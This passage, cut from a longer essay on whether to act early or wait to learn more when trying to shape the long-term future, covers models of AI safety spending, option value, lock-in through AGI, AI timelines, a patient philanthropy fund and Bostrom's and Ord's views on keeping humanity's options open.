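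He makes an exception for specific research that shows whether a risk is credible or which parts of it need attention, because it helps to set the course. Early research might also make a subject respectable enough to attract academics, or give a new movement something concrete to raise money for. In each case, the reason to do the research early is its effect on later work, even if it doesn't reduce the danger directly.

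Ord therefore accepts much of the objection that we know too little to act now. He would leave most specific work on distant dangers until later, and MacAskill would class recruiting and saving as investment. But course setting is different, because if early actors leave it to their successors, the successors inherit their mistakes.

A researcher may need to do some specific work before she can set a course. A reader of Ord's essay objected in 2014 that people learn things from concrete research that they cannot learn from abstract theory. He compared it to software development, where people try something, see how it works and then decide what to do next. He added that people who only talk about doing research attract others who like to talk about it.

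### The essay twelve years later

Ord used AI as his main example. In a then-recent survey of 174 experts, the median date for a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI was 2040. Among a group of leading researchers, it was 2050. He concluded that most of the risk from AI was 25 to 35 years away, which left plenty of time for growth and course setting.

Those dates reflect only what experts expected in 2014. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), an interview recorded in July, Ord explains why he thinks transformative AI (AI powerful enough to change society profoundly) is likely a decade away. That is only about four years earlier than the survey's 2040, although the two descriptions of AI differ. The expected time left has fallen from 26 years to about ten, mostly because twelve years have passed. A movement growing at 20% a year would grow about 115-fold in 26 years, but only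 sixfold in ten. By Ord's reasoning, specific research should now take a larger share of the effort than it did in 2014.

Ord (2026) argues in *Broad Timelines* that slower work, such as building fields and doing foundational research, is still worthwhile because AI may come much later than the central estimate, which would give this work time to produce results.

Uncertainty about when dangers will arrive can also favour specific research. In *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, Cotton-Barratt (2015) replied to Ord that only people alive now can prepare for dangers that come early, while many others will have time to prepare for later ones. He compared an extra unit of work on AI that arrives within twenty years with the same work on AI that arrives in the fifty years after that. He assumed that when nobody knows how hard a problem is, the chance of solving it rises with the logarithm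 of the total work done. On that assumption, an extra hour is worth ten times as much on a problem that will receive a tenth of the work.

Cotton-Barratt's colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute supplied the estimates. By their median figures, early AI was 0.22 times as likely as later AI, work aimed at early AI was 1.5 times as relevant because the problem was easier to see, and later AI would receive ten times as much work in total. Multiplying these figures makes work on early AI about 3.3 times as valuable as work on later AI. But in a second model, where work done now attracts more work later, preparing for later AI was about 1.5 times as valuable as preparing for early AI. Cotton-Barratt noted that replacing one colleague's estimates with another's might reverse the result.

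In January 2026, Toby Tremlett featured Ord's essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to do as much good as they can. He asked whether their movement had divided its resources well since 2014, and polled readers on whether it should have invested more in community growth at the expense of research. Three readers replied to the essay. One thought it should have, because the movement still lacked the talent and power that big problems demand. Another thought more investment in growth might have been worthwhile. The third said her answer depended largely on her view that people who expect AI soon have too much influence on the discussion. Three comments don't show whether Ord was right, but the third shows that even with hindsight, people's answers can depend on what they expect to happen next.

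### Research that loses its value

Findings from early research may be out of date by the time anyone needs them. *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) includes this problem in a model of how quickly to spend money on making artificial general intelligence (AGI) safe. AGI is AI with roughly the range of abilities that people have. In the model, a single funder spends money each year on research and on influence over AI developers, and invests the rest. The funder tries to maximize the chance of a good outcome without knowing when AGI will arrive.

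With their main settings, the stock of useful research changes each year by

(research spending)^0.3 − 0.03 × (existing stock)

Because of the exponent, doubling a year's spending produces only about 23% more new research. The last term means old research loses about 3% of its value each year, so half its value is gone after 23 years. Cook and Corlouer thought the true rate could be anywhere from 1% to 20%. Influence fades much faster, at about 25% a year, partly because the developers a funder knows may fall behind their rivals.

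A loss of 3% a year may be optimistic for some research. Cook and Corlouer guessed that only 1–30% of the research on the language models of 2022 would still be useful if AGI did not arrive until 2050. At a 3% annual loss, 43% would still be useful after those 28 years. Their guess implies a loss of about 4% to 16% a year.

Even so, the loss of value is not enough to make waiting better in this model. Suppose the funder has ten units to spend on research over ten years. If he spends them all in the last year, he gets about 2 units of research, or about 2.5 if the money has doubled by then. If he spends one unit every year, he gets ten units of research, of which 8.8 remain useful at the end. Even with a loss of 20% a year, 4.8 units remain. This is a version of Ord's serial depth, because money can't buy ten years of research in one year.

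Cook and Corlouer tentatively concluded that funders should spend at least 5% of their capital on AI risk each year, and in some cases up to 35%. They estimated that funders were spending no more than 3%. In their middle case, with a 50% chance of AGI by 2040, the best average rate for the rest of the 2020s was about 12%. Following the best schedule was usually only 5–15% better than spending whatever the fund earned. When they later allowed for uncertainty about nearly all the settings at once, the best constant rate was 4–6%.

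Another model gives lower spending rates. In *How Do AI Timelines Affect Giving Now vs. Later?*, funders should spend nothing on research yet if AGI is very unlikely this decade, and about 3% a year once the median estimate for its arrival is within a few decades. *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* adds that the best rate stays below 5% even if AGI is likely to come soon, but also states that the model is not correct. In both models, funders should spend faster as AGI gets closer, but the rates differ too much to settle how much anyone should spend.

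Some of the 2022 assumptions are also out of date. Cook and Corlouer cited a median forecast of 2040 for AGI, then 18 years away, while Ord's more recent estimate is about ten years. A shorter timeline would favour faster spending. Their figures for money now look much too high. More than half of the $32.3 billion they counted as available to the effective altruism movement belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed the month after they published. They also assumed that the movement's money was growing at 20% a year, based on its growth since 2015. Without his fortune, the same figures give growth of about 6% or 7% a year.

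Less money and slower growth both favour slower spending in Cook and Corlouer's model. A poorer funder does better to save until he can afford enough work to make a real difference. Halving his starting money reduced his discounted chance of success from about 0.32 to 0.22. But even with much slower growth, the best spending rate was higher than funders' actual rate.

Cook and Corlouer consider the lack of outside research the biggest weakness of their model. The model's funder gets only the research he pays for, although universities might produce much of it without him. They observe that this omission hardly matters if outsiders do very little research, and that the funder's own schedule hardly matters if they do a great deal. His money makes the most difference when outsiders do a moderate amount, which is also where the model is least reliable.

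### Wrong frameworks and slow feedback

The model also represents research as a single quantity that only grows or fades. But research can mislead people if it starts from a false assumption, like the hiker's careful calculations with a broken compass. Suppose a study raises p from 60% to 80% if its framework is sound, and lowers it to 50% if it isn't. If the framework has a two-thirds chance of being sound, p rises to 70% on average, as in the budget example. If the chance is only a third, p stays at 60% on average and the money is wasted. A donor who knew how doubtful the framework was could give the study less weight, but early researchers often have no other framework to compare it with.

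An early actor can partly protect herself by funding groups that start from different assumptions, or by paying people to look for mistakes in the work she relies on. This costs more than funding a single group, but if the groups disagree, she learns that p is lower than she thought, which could stop her from doing harm.

Other research is slow because it depends on feedback. Someone who wants to know how accurate ten-year forecasts are can pay for a larger sample today, but she will still have to wait until 2036 to check them. If nobody records forecasts now, people in 2036 will have nothing to check. This kind of learning falls between exogenous and endogenous because it requires both an early start and time to pass.

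### Which questions can early research answer?

Early research is most promising for questions that need thought or observation but no new events. For example, a donor in 1920 could have paid philosophers to work on population ethics. MacAskill's open questions about tiny probabilities of enormous benefits and about moral uncertainty seem similar. Philosophers may never agree on the answers, and money may not make them think much faster, but waiting fifty years to start gains nothing. Observation can also establish some facts about the physical world early. Astronomers could calculate an asteroid's orbit before it came close.

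Research done before a technology is built is less useful for learning how it will work. It can show whether a danger is credible and what evidence would reveal it, which is the exception Ord made. But it can't determine details that depend on how engineers eventually build the technology, so detailed plans are the part of early research most likely to go out of date.

The hardest questions are about people who do not exist yet. An early actor can study how often the trustees of old foundations stayed loyal, and she may learn something from history about how values change. But she cannot find out through research today what her own trustees will do in two hundred years, or whether their values will be better than hers.

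## What is lost by waiting to learn?

Someone deciding whether to act early will learn some of what she needs to know only by waiting, however much she spends on research. While she waits, she may lose the opportunity she hoped to use. Economists have studied this trade-off since the 1970s, mostly in decisions about land and the climate, and their answers depend on which choices people can later undo.

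### The dam and the valley

In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher asked whether to develop a piece of wild land when nobody knows how much people will value it later. A town that preserves a valley can still flood it in ten years, but flooding is irreversible.

Suppose that, over the next ten years, a dam would be worth 1 unit more to a town than the valley it would flood. After that, there is a 50% chance that the dam will be worth 8 units more than the valley and a 50% chance that it will be worth 6 units less. Building now has an expected value of 1 + 4 − 3, or 2, which is better than never building. But if the town will know in ten years which case it is in, it can wait and build only in the good case, which has an expected value of half of 8, or 4. By waiting, the town gives up ten years of cheap electricity but avoids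 the risk of building a dam it would regret.

If the town learned nothing in those ten years, waiting would be worth only 1 unit. The other 3 units are option value, the value of keeping a choice open until one knows more. Option value doesn't depend on the town disliking risk, since the example compares only averages. Claude Henry similarly showed in *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty* (1974) that planners who replace uncertain future values with their averages will choose the irreversible option too often.

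This seems to support the epistemic immaturity objection, because a donor can still spend money she has saved but can't recover money she has spent. But the example assumes the town will still be able to build in ten years. If there is only a 40% chance of that, waiting is worth 0.4 × 4, or 1.6, and the town should build now.

### When delay is irreversible too

Economists who applied this reasoning to climate change found that both emitting carbon dioxide and cutting emissions can be irreversible. Much of the carbon dioxide we emit stays in the air for a very long time. But if warming turns out milder than expected, nobody can recover the money spent on replacing power stations early. Charles Kolstad compared the two effects in *Learning and Stock Effects in Environmental Regulation* (1996) and found that the prospect of learning can favour smaller cuts in emissions today. Past emissions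 restrict later choices only if people learn that warming is so harmful that they would want less carbon dioxide in the air than they could achieve by ending emissions.

In *Global Warming, Irreversibility and Learning* (1997), Alistair Ulph and David Ulph showed that Arrow and Fisher's conclusion does not generally hold for climate change. The prospect of learning may favour doing more now or doing less, depending on what people could correct afterwards.

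Extinction is the most extreme loss that waiting could allow, since nobody would be left to correct mistakes. A donor who saves all her money while she studies engineered pathogens keeps her own options open but does nothing to protect humanity's. Spending some of it on pandemic defences may preserve more options than saving it all.

David Collingridge described a related problem, known as Collingridge's dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. One of his examples is an early British royal commission on the motor car, which thought the worst problem was the dust that cars raised from untarred roads.

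In the formula from the first section, waiting raises the chance of choosing rightly (p) but lowers leverage (L). In the running example, p rises from 60% to 80%, which, with a harm ratio (h) of 1, triples the value of acting from 0.2 to 0.6 per unit. But if the technology has become ten times as hard to change by then, the successor achieves only 0.06 per unit. Waiting is better only if the difficulty rises less than threefold.

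Collingridge recommended favouring decisions that people could correct later. Mistakes then do less harm, but somebody still has to choose the correctable technology while its effects are unknown.

### How long can she wait?

The running example has so far assumed that the opportunity will still be there when the successor is ready. If the yearly chance of losing it is r, then S in the formula is (1 − r)^t after t years. Waiting for knowledge that triples the value of acting is better as long as

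3 × (1 − r)^t > 1

The table gives the longest worthwhile wait, assuming equal leverage and that the money doesn't grow. It also includes less harmful mistakes, for which knowing more brings a smaller gain.

| Yearly chance of losing the opportunity | Mistakes only waste resources (h = 0) | Mistakes do half as much harm as successes do good (h = 0.5) | Mistakes do equal harm (h = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
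| 1% | 29 years | 56 years | 109 years |
| 5% | 6 years | 11 years | 21 years |
| 10% | 3 years | 5 years | 10 years |

An early actor who fears doing harm can therefore justify waiting much longer than one who fears only waste. Investment returns would extend all these times. For example, if her share of the world's wealth grew by 1% a year, the 21 years would become about 27.

In practice, she won't know when the knowledge will come, but she can judge how likely it is to come before the opportunity closes. If h is 1, acting now gets her 0.2 for certain, while waiting gets her 0.6 if the knowledge comes in time and nothing otherwise, so waiting is better if the chance of its coming in time is above one in three. If h is 0, that chance has to be above three in four.

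She might also get a warning before an opportunity closes. If she always got one in time to use the opportunity, she would lose almost nothing by waiting. She would get 0.6 if the knowledge came first and 0.2 if it didn't. A warning is much less useful for work that takes years, such as negotiating a treaty or training specialists, because it may come after she needed to start.

### How fast does the danger close the window?

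A risk of existential catastrophe high enough to alarm most people is still, by itself, a weak reason to hurry. Ord estimates a one in six chance of such a catastrophe this century, or about 0.18% a year if spread evenly. At that rate, an early actor could wait about 600 years for knowledge that tripled the value of acting. Even if mistakes only wasted resources, she could wait about 160 years.

But an opportunity to prevent a disaster also ends if the danger passes safely. Suppose there is a 5% chance each year that a new weapon will go through its most dangerous period, and a 10% chance that this ends in extinction. The risk of extinction is then 0.5% a year, but the chance of losing the opportunity to make that period safer is 5% a year. For someone who wants to work on a particular danger, the 5% figure determines how long she can wait.

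Preventing human extinction may matter less if another civilisation would eventually take our place. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill puts the chance that another species would rebuild civilisation at more than 50% if humans died out and most other mammals survived. Even if no species did, he gives roughly even odds that aliens would eventually settle our part of the universe. If both chances were 50%, there would be a 25% chance that the region stayed empty. Someone who expected any replacement to be as good as humanity would then value preventing extinction about 75% less. In the formula, this lowers the leverage of preventing extinction without allowing any more time to do it.

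### Why lock-in might come soon

A future with people in it could also become very hard to change. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman examine this possibility in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022). MacAskill adopts their definition, under which an event locks in a feature of society if the feature's long-run outcome was quite uncertain before the event and far fewer outcomes are likely afterwards. The feature may keep changing. If one country came to dominate the world, for example, its system of government might later change a great deal, but many other futures would already be impossible.

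MacAskill accepts that society has constantly changed so far, but thinks the main causes of change may disappear. Rulers die, they can't fully determine what their successors will value, and their institutions stop serving their original aims. AGI might remove all three causes. A government could train an AGI to enforce a particular constitution and put it in charge of a largely automated army and police force. The government could keep copies of the AGI in several places and reload the original from time to time to check that later versions still had the same goal, which MacAskill compares to consulting the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton about the American constitution.

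Rulers might also live indefinitely or copy themselves. If Stalin had been able to make an AI that closely imitated him, every member of the Politburo, the police and the army could have been a copy of him. Or rulers might design a population that wanted to obey. MacAskill points out that such a dictatorship would not need to spy on anyone, because it would know that nobody would rebel. Even without a dictator, the moral change that comes when one generation replaces another could end if parents and companies chose the values of every new mind.

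Outside pressure could weaken as well. Once people had discovered nearly every useful technology, new inventions would no longer upset the balance of power. A single dominant state would have no rivals. And if star systems are much easier to defend than to attack, whoever settles them first might keep them for good.

MacAskill adds that rulers would not need all these powers at once. A government that could stay in control for ten years might use that time to find a way to stay for another twenty, and then another forty. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity" and thinks people may already be able to reach it.

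How long such a regime would last depends on how quickly its risk of failing fell. If it had a 90% chance of surviving each stage, it would have about a 59% chance of surviving the first five, which total 310 years, and it would almost certainly fall eventually. If its chance of failing started at 10% and halved at each stage, it would have about an 81% chance of lasting forever. MacAskill's argument requires the risk to decline in roughly this second way.

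*Until the stars burn out* raises the same difficulty for lock-in generally, since even a tiny yearly chance that it ends adds up over very long periods. A regime with a one-in-a-million chance of ending each year would last a million years on average, a thousandth of the time the Earth should stay habitable. No one could plan to wait that long, but most of the future would still be open.

Holden Karnofsky has argued that this could be the most important century in history. In *Weak point in most important century*, he calls his earlier treatment of lock-in "pretty hand-wavy" and notes that no detailed technical report supports it. The mechanisms MacAskill describes are also mostly inferences about technologies that do not exist, so someone who acts early has little evidence for estimating how likely those mechanisms are.

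### When AGI might arrive

In July 2026, the forecasting site Metaculus gave October 2032 as its central estimate for the first general AI system. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026) reported a median expert forecast of 2050, using a demanding definition of AGI and assuming that it arrives before 2100.

If the yearly chance of losing an opportunity is constant and new knowledge would triple the value of acting, the longest worthwhile wait for that knowledge is about 1.6 times the median time until the opportunity closes. For an opportunity that closes when AGI arrives, that limit is a little under ten years on the earlier forecast and about 38 years on the later one. Someone who would need a 20-year study to learn what to do should act on her present knowledge under the earlier forecast and wait under the later one. If mistakes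 only waste resources, the limits fall to about two and a half years and ten years, so she should act without waiting for the study under both forecasts.

### Leaving problems to AI

AGI might also provide the knowledge she is waiting for. It could be better informed than any human trustee who might succeed her, so perhaps she should only try to make it safe and leave everything else to it.

MacAskill and Moorhouse's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) starts from the premise that AI able to replace human researchers would produce a century of technological progress in less than ten years. Computing power for running AI has been growing about 2.5-fold a year, and the amount of work each unit of it can do has been growing about tenfold a year. If both trends continued, the number of AI researchers could grow about 25-fold a year, compared with less than 5% a year for total human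 research effort.

MacAskill and Moorhouse agree that people can leave some problems to aligned superintelligence, meaning AI that is far more capable than any person and reliably pursues the goals people intend it to have. If AI will soon discover drugs much faster, money spent searching for them by hand today will make a difference only until then. They expect nanotechnology and technologies for changing people's preferences to come late too, so they see limited value in preparing for either now, beyond having a few people develop expertise.

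Other problems may arise before we have the AI that could solve them. An ambitious politician or company executive might use a moderately capable AI to seize power, and would then control the superintelligence that came later, so others could not use it to restore the balance of power. Propagandists may also be able to use AI to mislead the public before anyone can use it to protect the public.

Some solutions also need an early start. Countries are already setting precedents for the use of autonomous weapons. MacAskill and Moorhouse expected major new agreements on outer space by around 2027, and noted that the last significant one had barely changed in nearly 60 years. Treaties take years to negotiate, and officials take years to learn what they need to know. Company heads and elected leaders usually stay in office for years, so those who hold power when superintelligence arrives may owe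 their positions to much earlier decisions.

Faster technological change would make these delays more serious because people would not speed up with it. If events moved ten times as fast, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare such a speed-up to a century of ordinary technological change in which everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Machines might produce scientific knowledge sooner and improve p, but opportunities might close before anyone had time to use that knowledge.

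In one of their examples, an agreement is possible only before the outcome is known. The United States and China could agree now that whoever develops superintelligence first will share the benefits. Each might prefer a guaranteed 20% of future resources to a 20% chance of getting all of them. If the value of resources rises with their square root, and having all of them is worth 1, the guarantee is worth about 0.45 and the gamble 0.20. Once the winner is known, that country has no reason to agree, so waiting to learn more would be a mistake even if learning took no effort or money.

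The case for starting early is weaker for their proposal to help responsible leaders gain influence over AI and hinder irresponsible ones. A donor can do great harm if she misjudges who is responsible, and she will often be judging rivals or friends. Limiting any small group's power is safer because she does not have to identify the responsible leaders in advance.

MacAskill and Moorhouse also suggest ways to get help from AI sooner. For instance, researchers could collect the data an AI would need for a particular task, and governments could remove rules that stop officials from using it. If these steps made the knowledge arrive two years sooner, more decisions could wait until then. They also suggest delaying some decisions, for example through an international agreement not to send settlers beyond the Solar System for now.

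### How MacAskill's position has moved

In 2020, MacAskill thought it quite unlikely that we live at the most influential time and concluded that impartial altruists should generally invest. By 2025, he said that events in our lifetimes were reasonably likely to affect the whole future, and urged people to prepare.

The earlier paper already contained some of the reasons for this change. He thought the strongest argument that we live at the hinge of history was that the world economy is growing unusually fast. Such growth cannot last, because after 10,000 years at even 2% a year, there would be 10¹⁹ times today's world output for every atom in the galaxy. If important technologies tend to appear during fast growth, some of the most important may appear soon. But he thought this gave little reason to pick our own century over the next few.

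He also argued that to go from a one in 100 million chance of being among the most influential people to one in ten, someone would need evidence that multiplied the odds about ten million times. A well-run trial that just reaches the usual standard of statistical significance multiplies them by about three. He doubted that informal arguments about AI could provide much stronger evidence than that. The arguments in *Persistent Path-Dependence* are still informal, and he does not revisit his earlier calculation there.

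The two positions are not directly opposed, because an event this century could have permanent effects even if a later century offered better opportunities. In the 2025 essay, he estimates that the variance in the future's value (a measure of how widely the possible outcomes differ) will fall by about a third this century. He thinks most of that fall will come from events other than extinction or a takeover by AI.

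We could crudely treat this as a one in three chance that any given opportunity will close by 2100, which makes S about two thirds. If later people would do three times as much good with each unit of resources, leaving resources to them would still be twice as good as using them now. If mistakes only waste resources, later people would do just a third more good with each unit, and leaving resources to them would be worth about 11% less than acting now. Someone could therefore accept MacAskill's estimate about lock-in and still think that patient giving is better in some fields. But variance doesn't measure how much an extra donor can achieve, and the opportunities that close first may be the most valuable.

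### Does the danger have to be brief?

People who want to act early often say that the risk of extinction is very high now. The philosopher David Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, argues that this can make reducing the risk less valuable. In his simplest model, every century of human life has the same value and carries the same risk. If the risk is 20%, humanity can expect only about four more centuries after surviving this one. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth raises the chance of surviving it from 80% to 82%. Survival would give humanity about five centuries, counting this one, so the extra two percentage points are worth about a tenth of a century. If the risk were 2%, cutting it by a tenth would be worth the same, because a longer expected future would offset the smaller gain in survival.

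Reducing the risk is much more valuable if the danger is brief and humanity is very safe afterwards. *High risk, low reward*, a later version of Thorstad's paper, compares someone who faces a 20% chance of dying each day for a weekend with someone who faces the same daily chance for a year. The first person should spend a great deal on surviving. The second will almost certainly die whatever he does, and might do better to enjoy the time he has left.

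Suppose the risk is 20% a century for two centuries and then falls to 0.1% a century. In Thorstad's model, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is then worth 16 centuries of human life. The same cut is worth 2.8 centuries if the dangerous period lasts ten centuries, and only 0.1 if it lasts 50. If the dangerous period lasts two centuries but the later risk is 1% a century, the cut is worth 1.6 centuries.

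The same model has a consequence for waiting that Thorstad does not draw. Suppose humanity has to survive two dangerous centuries to reach safety. Cutting the second century's risk by a tenth then increases its chance of reaching safety as much as cutting the first century's by a tenth. If the two cuts cost the same, a donor could wait a century, learn more, and lose almost nothing, but she would lose nearly everything if she waited two. A brief danger is therefore an argument against waiting until it has passed, but a much weaker argument against waiting for part of it.

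Thorstad doubts that the danger will be brief. If it comes from powerful technology, more powerful technology may well make it worse. Carl Sagan and Toby Ord hope that humanity will become wiser, but Thorstad thinks they say too little about how that would happen or how much safer it would make us. Greater unity, for example, would help, but he thinks the risk has to fall much further than that would achieve. A world government would care about only twenty times as many people as a country with 5% of the world's population does, and less than seven times as many as China or India.

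Settling other planets would mainly protect us from natural disasters. Ord estimates the existential risk from these at one in ten thousand this century, and the total risk at one in six, so removing the natural risk would hardly change the total. Another argument is that richer societies will spend more on safety, since they gain less from extra consumption and have more to lose. Thorstad replies that much of the danger comes from technology itself, and that each country would rather leave the spending to others.

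He does not discuss the argument that AI will end the dangerous period, for example by putting the world under one authority able to control every other threat, because he thinks it raises too many questions for one paper. But most of the claims about lock-in above are based on this possibility. His criticism is strongest against people who expect slow improvements in wisdom or government to make us safe. It leaves open whether AI could make the world much safer within a few decades. An authority strong enough to do that might also be able to lock in its own values.

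### Thinking one's own moment unique

People have been wrong before about whether they were living at a uniquely important moment. MacAskill quotes Li Si, a philosopher and adviser in ancient China, who urged the ruler of Qin to conquer the remaining states at once. "This is the one moment in ten thousand ages," Li Si said, warning that if the ruler delayed, the feudal lords would recover and form an alliance that nobody could defeat.

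MacAskill uses the quotation to show that events look important to the people living through them. We can see what is at stake now far more easily than we can imagine what will matter in a thousand years. He adds that people who want more work on preventing extinction, himself included, have a motive to believe the danger is great.

Li Si may still have been right that his opportunity would not last. Qin did conquer the other states, and China became an empire. His mistake, if he made one, was to rank that moment above anything in the next ten thousand ages, which he had no way to judge. He also had a reason to sound certain, because he wanted the ruler to follow his advice.

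A donor needs to know how likely a particular opportunity is to close before she learns enough to use it well, not whether her moment is unique. In the running example, she should act on a warning of this kind if it is more than two thirds likely to be right, or more than a quarter if a mistake would only waste her money. She can't learn from one quotation how often such warnings are false, but if most are, she will need good evidence before acting on one that could lead her to do harm.

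### Which choice counts as waiting?

In disputes about a new technology, both sides can say they are waiting to learn. A company may ask a government not to regulate its product until the effects are clearer, while its critics ask it not to release the product until then. Arrow and Fisher's example gives a reason to prefer whichever course is easier to reverse. Releasing the product keeps more choices open if the government can easily ban it later, but holding it back keeps more open if users could make copies that nobody could recall.

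Slowing events down gives people more time to learn before they have to choose. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, called for companies to coordinate their pace. If such an agreement cut the yearly chance of losing an opportunity from 10% to 5%, the longest worthwhile wait in the running example would rise from about 10 years to 21. The agreement would help much less if the knowledge came only from building more advanced AI, because the slowdown would delay the knowledge too.

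MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest three ways to slow change when AI begins to transform research. A leading country could build a large enough lead to slow down, though it would have to convince other countries that it would share the benefits. Governments could require tests before companies release a system, probably under an international agreement. Or developers could improve their methods sooner, so that fewer easy improvements were left when the fastest period began.

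The last proposal would spread the change over more years by starting it earlier. A developer could therefore cite the need for more time to think as a reason to go faster now. Whether the proposal would work depends on how much the early progress slows what comes later. If it only brings the whole process forward by two years, people will have two fewer years to prepare.

### A fund built to wait

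Founders Pledge's Patient Philanthropy Fund puts the case for waiting into practice. It invests donations until its committee finds an exceptional opportunity to protect the long-term future, which might take years or even centuries. Philip Trammell, whose research inspired Founders Pledge's work on when to give, sits on the committee.

The fund has about $3.25 million, currently invested in a low-cost global share index. Founders Pledge pays the running costs. Once the fund reaches $10 million, it will consider a wider range of investments. It will become an independent charity after ten years or when it reaches $100 million. With returns of 7% a year and no further donations, it would take about 17 years to reach $10 million and about 51 to reach $100 million.

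Giving What We Can, which promotes effective giving, no longer lists the Patient Philanthropy Fund as a recommended programme, according to its page on the fund, though it still accepts donations for it. The organisation now recommends only those chosen by evaluators it has investigated and decided to rely on. It removed the fund under that rule, not because of a judgement about the fund's work.

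The committee gives away less than 1% of the fund each year to stay in practice at making grants. It gave $2,000 in 2023 for work on reducing existential risk, and $2,600 in 2024 for British policy on extreme risks from AI and biotechnology. In September 2025, it gave $5,393, about 0.17% of the fund's present value, to METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do and how quickly their abilities are growing.

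METR's measurements could help the committee recognise when to spend the fund. The committee can spend all of it at any time, so it can respond to a warning, unlike trustees bound to wait until 2200. But training people or negotiating a treaty takes years, and money spent after a warning can't make up for the lost time. Grants of a few thousand dollars a year will not start much of that work in advance.

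## Can one act early without fixing today's values in place?

Someone who acts early can try to ensure that later people can choose well, and leave them to decide what the future should be like. This gives her an alternative to both imposing her own values on the future and saving her money for people whose values may be better. If she can do this without a settled view of the best future, much of the moral half of the epistemic immaturity objection no longer applies to her.

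The main argument for this approach comes from Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013). Bostrom thinks our present theories of value may well be confused, and that we may not yet be able even to imagine the best futures. If so, preserving and ideally improving our ability to recognise what is valuable and steer towards it has great option value. Unlike the town in the dam example, which knew what it wanted and was waiting to learn a fact, humanity on this argument still has to learn what it should want.

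Bostrom imagines a perfectly reliable genie who offers to grant humanity any wish about its future. Even if everyone agreed on the wish, we would run a serious risk of choosing a future that looked like the best possible but turned out dismal. He would rather humanity first gain much better knowledge and judgement, more ability to coordinate across the world, and far more technology and resources, without corrupting its values on the way. Coordination and technology give people more options. Judgement helps them foresee the results of each, and good values make them want the right ones.

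Bostrom's rule of thumb, "maxipok", is to maximise the probability of an OK outcome, meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. Besides extinction and permanent stagnation, he counts it as a catastrophe if humanity develops advanced technology but irreversibly misuses it and so achieves only a small part of the value it could have had. He acknowledges that identifying such a future requires a value judgement. That judgement is easy in some cases, such as a small population living miserably in a ruined environment while powerful technology lies unused, but highly controversial in others, such as far-reaching changes to human nature.

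### Somewhere to stop and think

In *The Precipice*, Toby Ord divides humanity's task into three phases. People first reach existential security, where existential risk is low and stays low. They then work out what kind of future would be best, in a phase he calls the "long reflection", and only afterwards try to achieve it. Ord doesn't expect them to settle every question first, but he wants them to be confident about the general shape of their aims before they take any bold step that could lock in much of the future, such as redesigning human biology.

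Estimates of how long this would take vary widely. Ord writes of centuries or more, and MacAskill once suggested perhaps a million years. Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, quoted in *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020), suggests "perhaps tens of thousands of years", possibly before any decision to spread to the stars. If the Earth stays habitable for a billion years, ten thousand years is only a hundred-thousandth of that time.

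MacAskill now prefers a more general idea, of which the long reflection is one possible version. In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), he uses the title word for a stage at which society is heading towards a near-best future, even if nobody yet knows what that future would be like. He compares it to high ground that lost travellers climb to see where they are. They can tell that the climb will help even if they don't know their destination.

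MacAskill contrasts this with two other approaches. Utopians design an ideal society and aim for it, but their descendants have usually found the design appalling. Others follow what Karl Popper called piecemeal engineering and solve the most urgent problems one at a time. MacAskill likes much about this second approach, but thinks it gives too little guidance when many huge problems arrive together, which he expects to happen when superintelligence arrives. People would have to decide, for example, whether to speed up AI to cure diseases sooner or slow it down to gain time for wiser decisions.

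MacAskill's comparison with the travellers is a little too reassuring. People know that high ground helps because many travellers have been lost before, but nobody has seen another civilisation reach a near-best future, so we have to guess which conditions put a society on track for one. His provisional list includes low catastrophic risk, open options, debates in which better arguments win, and enough stability that people can't easily overturn these arrangements. That last condition means that anyone who builds a viatopia early has to make some of their own choices hard to undo.

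### Three grades of early action

How much someone acting early needs to know about ethics depends on how much they try to settle. The table shows three levels of action.

| Grade | Example | What she has to know about values |
|---|---|---|
| Building general resources | Paying for scientific education | That the people who use the resources will do more good than harm with them |
| Keeping options open | Preventing a pandemic that could kill everyone | Which options are worth keeping, and that later people will choose among them tolerably well |
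| Fixing an outcome | Passing a law that nobody can ever change | What is right, in every situation the law will cover, for as long as it lasts |

General resources are useful for almost any aim. MacAskill borrows the idea from John Rawls, who used the term "primary goods" for things that rational people want whatever else they want, such as health and freedom of thought. MacAskill's equivalents for a whole society include wealth, scientific knowledge and the ability to avoid wars. People who provide these goods do not need a theory of the best future, just as Ord's early recruiters did not need to know exactly what their recruits would work on.

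Someone who leaves extra resources to her successors needs some confidence in them, because resources, like leverage, multiply harm as well as good. If a wrong choice does as much harm as a right one does good (a harm ratio, h, of 1), successors who are right only 45% of the time do an average of 0.1 units of net harm with each unit they receive. Passing on better judgement is safer because it raises the chance of choosing rightly (p), provided that the recipients also want to choose rightly.

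The order in which a society acquires resources matters too. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. A black ball is a discovery that makes it easy to do enormous damage, with no good defence against it. Nuclear weapons might have been one if they didn't require material that is rare and expensive to make. If a society draws a black ball before it can coordinate well enough to control the result, being richer and more inventive won't have helped. So the objection still applies to funding powerful technology early, but it hardly applies to funding better ways of settling disputes.

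Keeping options open can require change. Bostrom gives the example of a rocket in mid-air. It could hover for longer by burning just enough fuel to stay in place, but it would crash when the fuel ran out. It has to burn fuel faster for a while to reach space, where it can travel safely for a very long time. Someone acting early may likewise have to support large changes now so that people still have choices later, and she can be wrong about which changes are needed.

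Fixing an outcome is different because it replaces whatever later people would have chosen. If the running example's chances of 60% and 80% apply to a question of value and h is 1, an early actor who fixes her own answer can expect to do 0.2 units of good. Leaving the question to her successors would have been worth 0.6, so she loses 0.4 by fixing it.

### Should laws expire?

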